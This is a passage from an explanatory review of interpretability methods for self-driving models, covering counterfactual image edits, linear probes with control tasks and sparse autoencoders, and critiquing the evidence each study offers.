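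*OCTET* also measures the size of a change by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones, which can reduce the number of things an edit alters. Suppose a classifier's output flips once 2a + b reaches 1, where *a* is the change to the traffic light's code and *b* the change to the brake lights' code. With squared differences, the smallest change that flips the output is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which totals 0.20, so the edited image shows both lights altered. With absolute differences, that change totals 0.6, while changing only the traffic light (a = 0.5) totals 0.5, so the image shows only the traffic light altered.

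The scale of the codes also matters. If the generator stored brake lights in units four times as large, the condition would be 2a + 4b = 1. The smallest absolute change would then be 0.25, to the brake lights alone, even though the classifier had not changed. The "smallest" change is therefore smallest in the generator's units, and may not be to the most important cause.

*OCTET* found that the classifier's decisions to go forward or stop depended on the distance to the car in front and on its brake lights. Unexpectedly, in one scene the classifier did not output "stop" although the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the output changed when a different vehicle's brake lights were on.

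Zemni and colleagues also ran a user study with a planted fault. They trained a classifier to judge whether the car could turn right, but biased it so that a car on the left could also affect the answer. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw the *OCTET* edits. On new images without edits, the people who had seen the edits predicted the classifier's decision correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked to describe the classifier, 13 of the 20 people who had seen the edits mentioned the left side and seven missed it, while nobody in the other group mentioned it. The known fault makes this a better test than user studies that measure only prediction.

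Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that users of such methods choose in advance which features may change, and so may miss a smaller change elsewhere. They trained a generator that receives the image, the classifier's Grad-CAM map and the decision to aim for, and outputs an edited image. One part of its training penalty is

Σ |x − x′| · (1 − s)

where *x* and *x*′ are a pixel's values before and after the edit and *s* is its saliency, from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel by 50 brightness levels costs 5 if its saliency is 0.9 and 45 if it is 0.1. So *SAFE* tries to hold the non-salient pixels fixed.

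The edits flipped the decision in 93.8% of cases. In one example the generator faded out the car ahead to change "stop" to "go". In another it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow car and turned a street sign into a green traffic light, so it is unclear which of the three changes mattered. Samadi and colleagues conclude from such images that the classifier had learned to focus on relevant features. But training penalised changes outside the salient region, so the edits would concentrate inside it anyway. If Grad-CAM missed what the classifier was using, *SAFE* would probably miss it too.

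### Following a deleted object through Alpamayo 1

A planner outputs a path, so deleting an object from the scene can change that path a little or a lot. *What Do They See?* measured these changes for NVIDIA's VLA Alpamayo 1, then looked for traces of the deletions inside the model.

The team took the busiest front-camera frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, with 6 to 32 detected objects per frame. They painted out each object in turn with a Gemini image model, which gave about 3,000 pairs of original and edited images. Alpamayo 1 samples several possible paths for each image, so the team averaged them and scored each object by the average displacement error (ADE) between the mean paths with and without it.

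Some of the averages make sense. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23, though the software could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Larger objects also tended to have larger effects, possibly because they matter more on the road or because the image model had to fill in a larger area.

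The results for single objects are much weaker. Across three runs with different random seeds, 5.7% of objects kept the same influence rank within their scene, and about 40% of the top three stayed in the top three. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. The study interprets this as a sign that Alpamayo 1 responds to the scene as a whole, but random shifts would also bring the path closer about half the time. The study reports no control edit, such as painting out empty road, to show how much of the change in path is due to chance.

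To follow a deletion inward, the team compared latent features at each layer:

difference = 1 − cos(h, h′)

where *h* and *h*′ are the features for the original and the edited image. Features pointing in the same direction have a difference of 0, while (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a difference of 0.2. The comparison covered the three parts of Alpamayo 1:

- **The vision encoder** turns image patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers. At the place where the object had been, the differences were about one ten-millionth, and negative. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a negative difference is probably a rounding error, although the study reads it as a property of the painted region. It would be odd for a bus to vanish without a measurable change here, so this step may be faulty.
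- **The language model** showed almost no difference in its first 15 layers. After that, the difference at the object's tokens rose to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus also changed the tokens for the rest of the image.
- **The path generator** is supposed to learn about the scene through the last token of the language model's sequence, the handover token. The difference at this token peaked in layers 20 to 25 and then shrank, to a median of 0.0002 at the handover.

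The team sorted the deletions into four patterns by whether the difference at the handover and the change in path accuracy were each above or below their medians. Path accuracy here means how close the best sampled path comes to the recorded one.

| Pattern | Difference at handover | Change in path accuracy | Share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | large | large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | small | small | 33.1% |
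| Decoupled | large | small | 16.9% |
| Silent | small | large | 16.9% |

Because both measures are split at their medians, the four shares come in equal pairs, and each share would be 25% if the measures were unrelated. The handover token therefore carries some information about the effect on the path, but the two measures agree in only two-thirds of cases.

The silent objects changed the path by up to 1.18 metres but barely changed the expected route. The study offers two explanations. The objects' influence may bypass the handover token, or the path generator may amplify tiny differences in the token, in some scenes more than a thousandfold. These explanations don't fit together well, because if the influence bypasses the token, comparing the path with the token doesn't measure amplification. Chance differences between sampled paths could also account for some silent objects.

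The team could separate the first two explanations by copying the handover token from the edited run into the original run and checking whether the path changed to match. They only compared features, and they acknowledge that such comparisons can't identify which computations cause the output.

### Edits that should and should not matter

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, used edits to check whether a planner's latent features respond more to road users than to lighting and weather. Their planner compresses each camera frame into 16 tokens and predicts future tokens along with the path. They made 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four edits: removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian on an open road, turning day into night, and adding heavy rain. The score is the relative change in the features *z*:

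sensitivity = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖

They compared their 16 tokens with the features of three general-purpose image and video encoders.

| Features | Tokens per frame | Vehicle and pedestrian edits | Night and rain edits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | 16 | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 3,936 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 3,024 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 | 756 | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

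Only the 16 tokens changed more when a road user appeared or disappeared than when the light or weather changed. Some of that advantage comes from how the score is calculated. It covers all of an encoder's features, so a change confined to a few patches has little effect on it, whereas tokens that each summarise the whole frame avoid this problem. Suppose a hypothetical encoder has 100 patches, each with features of length 1. Removing a car changes 9 patches by 1 each, for a sensitivity of √9 / √100 = 0.3. Nightfall changes all 100 patches by 0.6, for a sensitivity of 0.6. The ratio is 0.5, although the patches that contained the car changed more than any patch did at nightfall.

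The scores also measure the features, not the path, so they don't show whether the planner braked for the inserted pedestrian. Weather is also relevant to driving, since a careful driver slows down in heavy rain.

### Artefacts, spare causes and control edits

An edit is a fair test only if it changes nothing except its target. Painting out a car may leave behind its shadow or its reflection on a wet road. The car will seem less important than it is if the planner responds to the shadow, and more important if the planner responds to a smear left by the editing. The image model must also fill in whatever the object was hiding, such as the road beyond a lorry, which could be empty or occupied.

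Jacob and colleagues note that their generator does not reproduce images exactly, so regions they did not target could still differ slightly from the original. Yang and colleagues had two people check every edited image for unfinished edits, unintended changes and visible artefacts, and rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. Checking by eye is worthwhile but can't catch everything a network might respond to. NVIDIA's PilotNet, for example, learned to steer by image distortions that were sometimes too subtle for people to see.

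Earlier frames and ego status can also make a removal test misleading. If the car had been slowing down behind a van, its recorded motion still shows the slowing after the van is erased from the image. A planner that copies past motion will keep braking, so the van will seem irrelevant. Giving Alpamayo 1 a single still image, with the other cameras blanked, avoids inconsistent frames, but the model does not normally drive this way. A simulator can render the scene again without the vehicle, so nothing has to be painted over.

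Even a perfect edit can mislead if several objects would each be enough to make the car brake, as with a hypothetical planner that brakes for either a lit lamp or a hazard. *What Do They See?* gives the example of a person on a crossing in front of two red lights. Deleting one object shows whether the planner needs it to brake. To learn whether that object alone is enough, the experimenter has to delete all the reasons to brake and put them back one at a time. Testing every combination is impractical, since a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. The traffic-light edit in *STEEX* was informative because it showed that a stopped car in the lane, which should have been enough for "stop", was not.

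Several control edits would help to rule out the other explanations:

- Run the unedited image several times with different random seeds, to measure how far the path moves by chance.
- Pass the image through the generator without removing anything, to measure the effect of redrawing it.
- Paint out a patch of empty road of the same size and in a similar position, to measure the effect of the painting.
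- Remove an object that should not matter, such as a car parked behind a fence.

Suppose removing a van moves the path by 0.5 metres, painting out an equally large patch of empty road moves it by 0.3 metres, and repeated runs on the unedited image differ by 0.1 metres. Most of the van's apparent effect could then come from the editing.

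## Linear probes of what a driving policy predicts

If removing a pedestrian from the image leaves the planned path unchanged, the network may not have encoded the pedestrian, or it may have encoded the pedestrian without using that information. A scene edit cannot distinguish these cases because it shows only how the output changes with the input. Linear probes test what can be decoded from the latent features in between.

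### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run a finished network on many frames, save the latent features from one layer, and label each frame with the fact they want to read. The label can be almost anything, even whether the policy later fails, but usually it describes the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The network stays frozen, and only the probe's weights *W* and offset *b* change during training:

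score = W · (f − μ) / σ + b

Here *f* is the list of features for one frame, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the training frames. Suppose a frame's two features are 2 and −1 after this rescaling. With weights of 1 and −0.5 and an offset of −1, the score is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives an 82% probability that a pedestrian is present. A fact with several possible values needs one score per value, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

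Probes are deliberately simple because an elaborate decoder could compute the answer itself from features that only weakly indicate it. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the features, so its success shows that the fact is easy to read from them. The fact may still be present when the probe fails, but in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the accuracy of a probe on the raw input. A network can only keep, discard or rearrange the information its input contains about the scene. If the input lists a car 20 metres ahead that is pulling away at 10 metres per second, a weighted sum of those two numbers predicts its distance one second later. Getting the same forecast from a probe on the network's features therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to predict.

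Another comparison tests whether the probe has merely memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from a language model's features. For their control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

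A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on the model's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

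A probe of a driving network might memorise places. For example, a pedestrian probe's training and test frames might all come from the same 100 junctions. As a control task, researchers could toss a coin for each junction and label all its frames with the result. If the probe scored 90% on pedestrians and 85% on the coin-toss labels, most of its accuracy on pedestrians could come from recognising the junction.

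*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the features contain the fact. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, because a word like "love" always has the same label in the task, even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the features came from a random, untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the features as well as on the probe.

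*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that shuffles the real labels among features from the same position in a text. An equivalent control for driving would shuffle the pedestrian labels among frames from the same junction, so that each junction kept its true share of pedestrians.

Researchers can also keep memorising from raising a probe's score. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), which is mainly about sparse autoencoders, keeps entire drives out of the probes' training data and lowers a probe's score if it can identify which drive a frame came from.

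*VITAL* (2026) tests its probe for reliance on ego status, eight numbers that describe the car's own state and its route. The probe predicts a compact code for the car's future path from these numbers and video features. The team shuffled the video features between scenes, so the probe received the right ego status but video features from the wrong scene. The average displacement error of the decoded path rose from 0.80 to 1.38 metres, and its planning score fell from 73.2 to 50.1 out of 100. The video features therefore contained information about each scene that helped to predict the path.

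### Decoders trained with the network

Many planners, including UniAD, have built-in decoders for things such as vehicles and lanes. Engineers train these decoders along with the network, and the decoders' errors adjust the network's features. An accurate map from such a decoder therefore shows that training taught the network to map the road. A probe is trained afterward and doesn't change the features, so its success shows that the information was already readable from them.

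Neither shows that the planner uses the information. The network's design is more informative on that point. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, by Sadat, Casas and colleagues, describes a network whose planner uses the predicted occupancy of the road directly to score possible paths, so errors in the occupancy map affect its choice. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), the planner in ParaDrive operates independently of the decoders, so its map could be perfect while the planner relied on something else. The same study removed several extra decoders from its own planner because early tests showed no clear improvement in closed-loop driving.

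Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners to make their features resemble those of a large pretrained vision model. In one planner, the overlap between the decoded map and the true one rose from 36.4% to 39.1%, and the planning score rose from 83.6 to 89.0 out of 100. When the vision model had random weights instead, both measures fell, to 30.7% and 82.0. But the team's best planner, which scored 92.3, was trained without a map decoder. Such a planner may still represent lanes and vehicles, which a probe could test.

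Some decoders fall between the two types. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a small image generator trained to turn a frozen driving network's features back into camera images. The images are coarse, and some of what they show could come from what the generator learned about how roads usually look rather than from the network's features, because the generator has far more capacity than a linear probe and was trained on thousands of road scenes.

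### Reading where vehicles will go

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to find out whether driving policies predict the movements of other vehicles. Their policies receive lists of vehicles and road points instead of camera images, so the results concern prediction and planning but not perception. The team probed three models:

- **A behaviour-cloning policy**, which learned by plain imitation from between 100 and 80,000 recorded scenes.
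- **A reinforcement-learning policy**, which learned in simulation on up to 10,000 scenes.
- **SMART**, an existing model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. It has no car of its own, so the team picked one vehicle to play that part and treated its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle.

All the scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so the team removed scenes with either before training the first two policies.

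More data made the policies drive better. On unseen scenes, the behaviour-cloning policy hit other vehicles in 18.3% of runs after training on 100 scenes and in 7.3% after 80,000. The reinforcement-learning policy hit other vehicles in 2.3% of runs after training on 10,000 scenes. Jeon and colleagues wanted to know whether the policies that drove better also predicted better.

They divided the area around the car into an 8-by-8 grid and trained probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy after one, two, three and four seconds. Some probes predicted the future positions of other vehicles, and others predicted the car's own future position, which the team treats as the car's plan. Each cell measures 12.5 by 12.5 metres, wide enough for three lanes, so a vehicle could often change lanes without leaving its cell. The team acknowledges that the grid may lose fine detail.

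The score is F1 averaged over the cells, with rare cells counting as much as common ones, so low scores are normal. If half of all vehicles were in one cell, a probe that always predicted that cell would be right half the time, but its average F1 would be about 1%. The table gives the gain over a probe on the raw input, in percentage points.

| Training scenes | Cloning, other vehicles, 1 s | Cloning, other vehicles, 4 s | Cloning, own car, 1 s | Cloning, own car, 4 s | Reinforcement, other vehicles, 1 s | Reinforcement, other vehicles, 4 s |
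|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 17.0 | 18.0 | not trained | not trained |

Linear probes recover more information about other vehicles from the behaviour-cloning policy's features than from its input, and for the next second this gain grows with data up to 10,000 scenes. But they predict where the car itself is going much better than where other vehicles are, with a total F1 score above 50% for the car and below 10% for the others. The probes also gained more on vehicles driving straight than on turning ones; turns and reversing are rare in the recordings.

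The reinforcement-learning policy's gain at four seconds disappeared by 10,000 scenes, even though it drove best then. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy increasingly discards information about the distant future. SMART matched the behaviour-cloning policy at one second and kept its gain at longer ranges. Comparisons between the models are rough because their inputs differ, and the reinforcement-learning policy's vehicles may move more predictably.

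The team did not run a control task with random labels. Memorisation is less of a concern here than in Hewitt and Liang's study, because a linear probe with 64 possible answers is small and the largest training sets had more than 100 million examples.

### Late recognition and empty roads

Averaging over all vehicles hides how the probes perform on the ones that matter. With more training data, the probes' advantage over the raw input became concentrated on vehicles that would soon be close to the car. Among these vehicles, however, the features did not distinguish those approaching from those moving away.

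Jeon and colleagues then looked at the seconds before collisions. For each grid cell they computed

change = (w − a) / a

where *w* is the average probability that the probe gave the cell shortly before a collision and *a* is its average over whole episodes. If a cell normally has a probability of 0.1 and rises to 0.3, the change is 2. An early warning would appear as a strong rise around the dangerous vehicle two to four seconds ahead. In the behaviour-cloning policy the rise was weak and scattered until the last second, when it became concentrated near the car. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, based on far fewer collisions.

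Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies recognise the critical vehicle too late to avoid it. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it covers only episodes that ended in a collision, so it excludes any in which a policy recognised a dangerous vehicle early and steered away. A comparison with near misses would show whether early recognition is associated with avoiding the crash.

In another test, the team removed random vehicles from 10,000 unseen scenes and let the policies drive. When the car was alone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations, although fewer vehicles should make driving easier. Training on more data reduced this drop in performance but did not remove it. Because the test measures driving itself, it is good evidence that the policies wrongly depended on other vehicles being present. A likely reason is that the recordings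 nearly always contain traffic, so an empty road was unfamiliar. The policies may also have used other vehicles to tell where the road goes.

### Correcting a prediction inside the network

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the predictions affect the plan. They took the features *g* of one other vehicle in an early layer and added the probe's weights for the cell where they wanted the network to "expect" that vehicle:

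g′ = g + α · (average of w over the future times)

Here *w* is the probe's list of weights for the chosen cell and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a vehicle's features are (1, 0), the weights for cell A are (1, 0) and those for cell B are (0, 1). The probe scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it predicts A. Adding twice the weights for B changes the features to (1, 2), and the probe now predicts B. The score for A is still 1, so the edit has outweighed the evidence for A without removing it.

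A second probe then read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some cases, the team moved the other vehicle's predicted position onto the car's path to see whether the plan avoided it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan improved.

| Model | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
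| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in a little over 60% of cases for each model. The behaviour-cloning policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

The counts cover changes in the plan that an imperfect probe decodes from the features. They do not include the action that the policy would have taken, and the team did not let the car drive on with the altered features to see whether it avoided a collision. The experiment therefore shows that information about one vehicle flows into the features from which the car's future can be read, but not that steering or braking depends on that information. Both policies already drive in a simulator, so a driving test with the altered features would be a natural next step.

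The team also tried adding the weights for randomly chosen cells, but reported only examples. The plan stayed the same in some and zigzagged in one. Without a success rate for random edits, we can't tell how many of the changes in the table any disturbance of the same size would have caused.

### What small vision-language models register

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They studied five models with fewer than four billion parameters, small enough for a car's computer. One came in two training variants, and another, DriveFusionQA, was tuned for driving. The models answer questions about images and do not plan a path.

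The team used CARLA to make sets of images that differ in one fact, at distances from 5 to 50 metres:

- whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present
- how many there are, from none to four
- which indicator light of a truck is on, or on which side of the road a pedestrian is walking
- whether a pedestrian or bicycle is heading left or right

For a two-way question, the probes had 800 training images at each distance and took 4,096 numbers from the language model for each image. A linear probe with more inputs than training images can fit any labels in its training data, so the team tested nearly all the probes on a town that was not in that data.

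In these models, a projector sits between the vision encoder and the language model and converts the features into a form that the language model can use. The probes showed where information was lost:

- **Presence** was almost perfectly readable at up to 20 metres from the middle of the vision encoder onwards. It was harder to read at longer distances, and the loss began in the vision encoder.
- **The truck's indicator** was unreadable in the vision encoder when the team averaged the features over the whole image. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, it was partly readable at short range. In the middle of the language model, accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers. At 20 metres or more, the vision encoder had already lost too much.
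- **Heading** was partly readable in the vision encoder at short range, especially for the bicycle, but the language model mostly failed to turn this into a usable answer. At 20 metres or more it was close to unreadable.

Averaging the features discards where things are in the image, so a probe on averaged features can miss a fact that is still present in their layout. Whether a fact counts as "unreadable" therefore depends on how the researchers compress the features.

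The table compares the models' own answers at 5 metres with those of a probe on the last layer. The probe reads the last token's features, which the model also uses to choose its answer. Guessing would give 20% accuracy for the count and 50% for the rest.

| Fact | Ovis2.5, answer / probe | InternVL3.5, answer / probe | DriveFusionQA, answer / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99.0% / 99.5% | 87.0% / 94.8% | 100% / 100% |
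| Number of pedestrians | 86.5% / 88.9% | 75.8% / 84.6% | 83.4% / 82.2% |
| Truck's indicator | 100% / 100% | 50.0% / 99.9% | 50.0% / 89.2% |
| Pedestrian's heading | 50.0% / 64.9% | 53.0% / 63.0% | 50.0% / 66.6% |
| Bicycle's heading | 49.0% / 84.0% | 50.0% / 79.0% | 50.0% / 79.4% |

Theodoridis and colleagues call a failure perceptual when a probe cannot recover the fact from the last layer, and cognitive when it can but the model still answers wrongly. Failures on the pedestrian's heading are mostly perceptual. InternVL3.5's failure on the indicator is clearly cognitive, since its answers were no better than guesses while a probe on the same features was almost always right. A better vision encoder might fix perceptual failures but not cognitive ones. Cognitive failures may arise partly because the model spreads its probability over several near-synonyms of the right answer, so that a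 wrong word gets the highest probability.

The probes also worked on real images. Trained only on simulated scenes, they correctly identified whether pedestrians were present in 82% to 98% of nuScenes images, depending on the model. They got the number of pedestrians right in 62% to 90% of images, although the counting test had only 52 images.

To test whether the models use the information the probes detect, the team added a probe's weights to the features and asked the model to describe the scene. Adding the direction from "person" to "no person" usually removed the person from the description and left the rest accurate. Success rates for pedestrians were between 94% and 100%, but the measure is lenient because the team tried five strengths for each image and counted it as a success if any of them worked. Unlike Jeon and colleagues' experiment, this one changed the model's output.

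DriveFusionQA was the exception. A probe could read the number of pedestrians from its features about as well as the model could state it. Yet adding the direction from one pedestrian to two changed only 3 of 38 descriptions, and the model often produced a stock sentence about the car driving forward slowly. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training for driving weakened the link between the count and the text, but they did not search thoroughly for the best layer or strength at which to add the direction.

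## Sparse autoencoders inside trajectory planners

A linear probe can find only facts that researchers have thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its units without labels, and researchers then work out what each one stands for.

Reading the latent features one at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen in tiny networks. One network had to store five concepts in two numbers. It stored only the two most important when the concepts were present most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each concept was usually absent. Overlapping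 concepts interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and leave open how far their results apply to real networks.

### Encoder, top-k rule and reconstruction loss

The two planner studies below use a version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models:

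z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here *x* is the list of latent features and *b* is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc gives every unit a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one unit's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units to rebuild the features as x̂. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared difference between *x* and x̂.

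Suppose a planner stores three concepts in two numbers: a red light as (1, 0), a left turn as (0, 1) and a car ahead as (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder has one unit for each concept, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, has no offset and keeps only one unit active.

| In the scene | Latent features | Red light score | Left turn score | Car ahead score | Rebuilt features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
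| Red light | (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.68 | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Car ahead | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Red light and left turn | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | (0.84, 1.12) | 0.04 |

The first latent feature is higher for the car ahead than for the red light, so it can't detect red lights on its own. The autoencoder identifies the right concept in both scenes. In the third scene it detects a car that isn't there, although the loss is only 2% of the squared size of the features.

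A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts represented by 100 numbers. Some concepts were much more common than others, as in real data. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts and the top-k type recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. This is a bad sign for driving, where the concepts that matter most, such as a child running into the road, are rare.

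Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model while holding some of their weights at or near random values. These did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the units could be described and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model through them. Units that look sensible and can be used to edit the model are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

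### A forerunner in motion forecasting

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) steered networks that forecast traffic from past positions and a map, without camera images. They collected latent features for opposite cases, such as slow and fast vehicles, and reduced the differences to a single direction, which they call a control vector. Adding the speed vector to a vehicle's features makes its forecast faster, and subtracting it makes it slower.

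Building the speed vector from a sparse autoencoder's units made the forecast speed respond only slightly more evenly to the strength of the edit, with a correlation of 0.993 between the two, compared with 0.988 without the autoencoder. In a more practical test, Taş and Wagner slowed the future traffic in Waymo recordings by about half. Applying the speed vector at the strength that matched this slowdown reduced the error of the best of six forecasts from 3.27 to 1.17 metres.

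### Units in a single-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner with a convenient bottleneck. All the information for planning passes through one list of 384 numbers, the query:

1. The query starts as a summary of the car's last four seconds of motion and its route intent, which is a command to go straight, left or right.
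2. In four transformer blocks, the query draws information from the front-camera image by attention.
3. The planner turns the final query into 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long.
4. A scorer predicts the average displacement error (ADE) of each path, and the planner picks the path with the lowest prediction.

The planner's ADE on Waymo validation data was 1.40 metres, slightly better than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three comparable planners.

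Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the query after each block. It has 384 units, no more than the query has dimensions, and 24 are active at a time. If the planner stores more than 384 concepts by superposition, the autoencoder has too few units to give each concept its own. In the last block, 44 of the units never activated on the validation data, so even fewer were in use.

**Clusters.** To find units that work together, the team excluded those active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of frames, then linked any two that tended to be active in the same frames. This produced four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 units. They assigned each frame to its most active cluster and labelled each cluster with its most common route intent. Two clusters were labelled as driving straight, one as turning left and one as turning right. The labels matched the route intent in 98.3% of frames.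 The rate was 99.8% for straight commands, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. One of the straight clusters corresponded to slow driving and the other to fast driving.

The 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds because route intent is one of the planner's inputs, so the query contains it before the planner has processed any image. The same is true of speed. The per-class figures also imply that between 77% and 90% of the frames have a straight command, so always answering "straight" would be right about that often. The clusters do show that the autoencoder can sort a known variable into separate groups of units without labels. A different grouping method gave 94.3% of the units the same label, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold for linking units.

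The team also measured how much the units depend on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner with all three route commands and two invented histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the units was due to each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
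| Route intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The combinations cover cases where the effect of one input depends on another, such as a unit that responds to a junction only when the command is to turn. About two-thirds of the variation does not involve the image. These shares depend on the design of the test, which gave the three commands equal weight and paired many images with histories that did not fit them. Even so, they make it hard to treat the units mainly as descriptions of the scene.

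Scene edits offer a more direct test. Gagvani and colleagues had an image model turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while the route command and past motion stayed the same. In one example, a red light strongly changed a handful of units, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the path. One edit that added a sign also deleted parked cars.

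**Steering single units.** To steer the planner, the team increased one unit, decoded the result back into a query and let the rest of the planner run:

z′ = max(0, z + α · s)

Here *s* is the unit's typical variation and α is the strength, up to 2. They tested every unit that was ever active, using the 64 frames where it was naturally strongest. Unit 137 had the clearest effect on braking. At full strength it increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations, with the effect in the same direction in all 64 frames. Unit 137 belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so the cluster's label would have been a poor guide to what the unit does.

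If a unit responds to a red light and the planner uses it to stop, then increasing that unit should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the units that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, comparing how each unit responded to the scene edit with how increasing it affected braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, which means that one effect accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. They call the agreement consistently positive but concede that some units that respond to an edit do not have a clear effect on braking. Both effects were measured by intervention, and together they suggest that most of these units, taken singly, do not carry the planner's response to a red light.

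**Correcting the scorer.** Finally, they tested whether the units are useful. They froze the planner and trained a small correction module that takes the units, a candidate path and its predicted error, and estimates how wrong the prediction is. Suppose the scorer predicts errors of 1.2 metres for path A and 1.3 for path B, so the planner picks A. If the module adds 0.7 to A and subtracts 0.1 from B, the corrected errors are 1.9 and 1.2, and the planner picks B.

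| Input to the correction module | Reduction in ADE | Average rank of the chosen path among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No module | none | 16.7 |
| Original query | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Randomly initialised encoder, trained for the task | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 3.44% | 15.6 |

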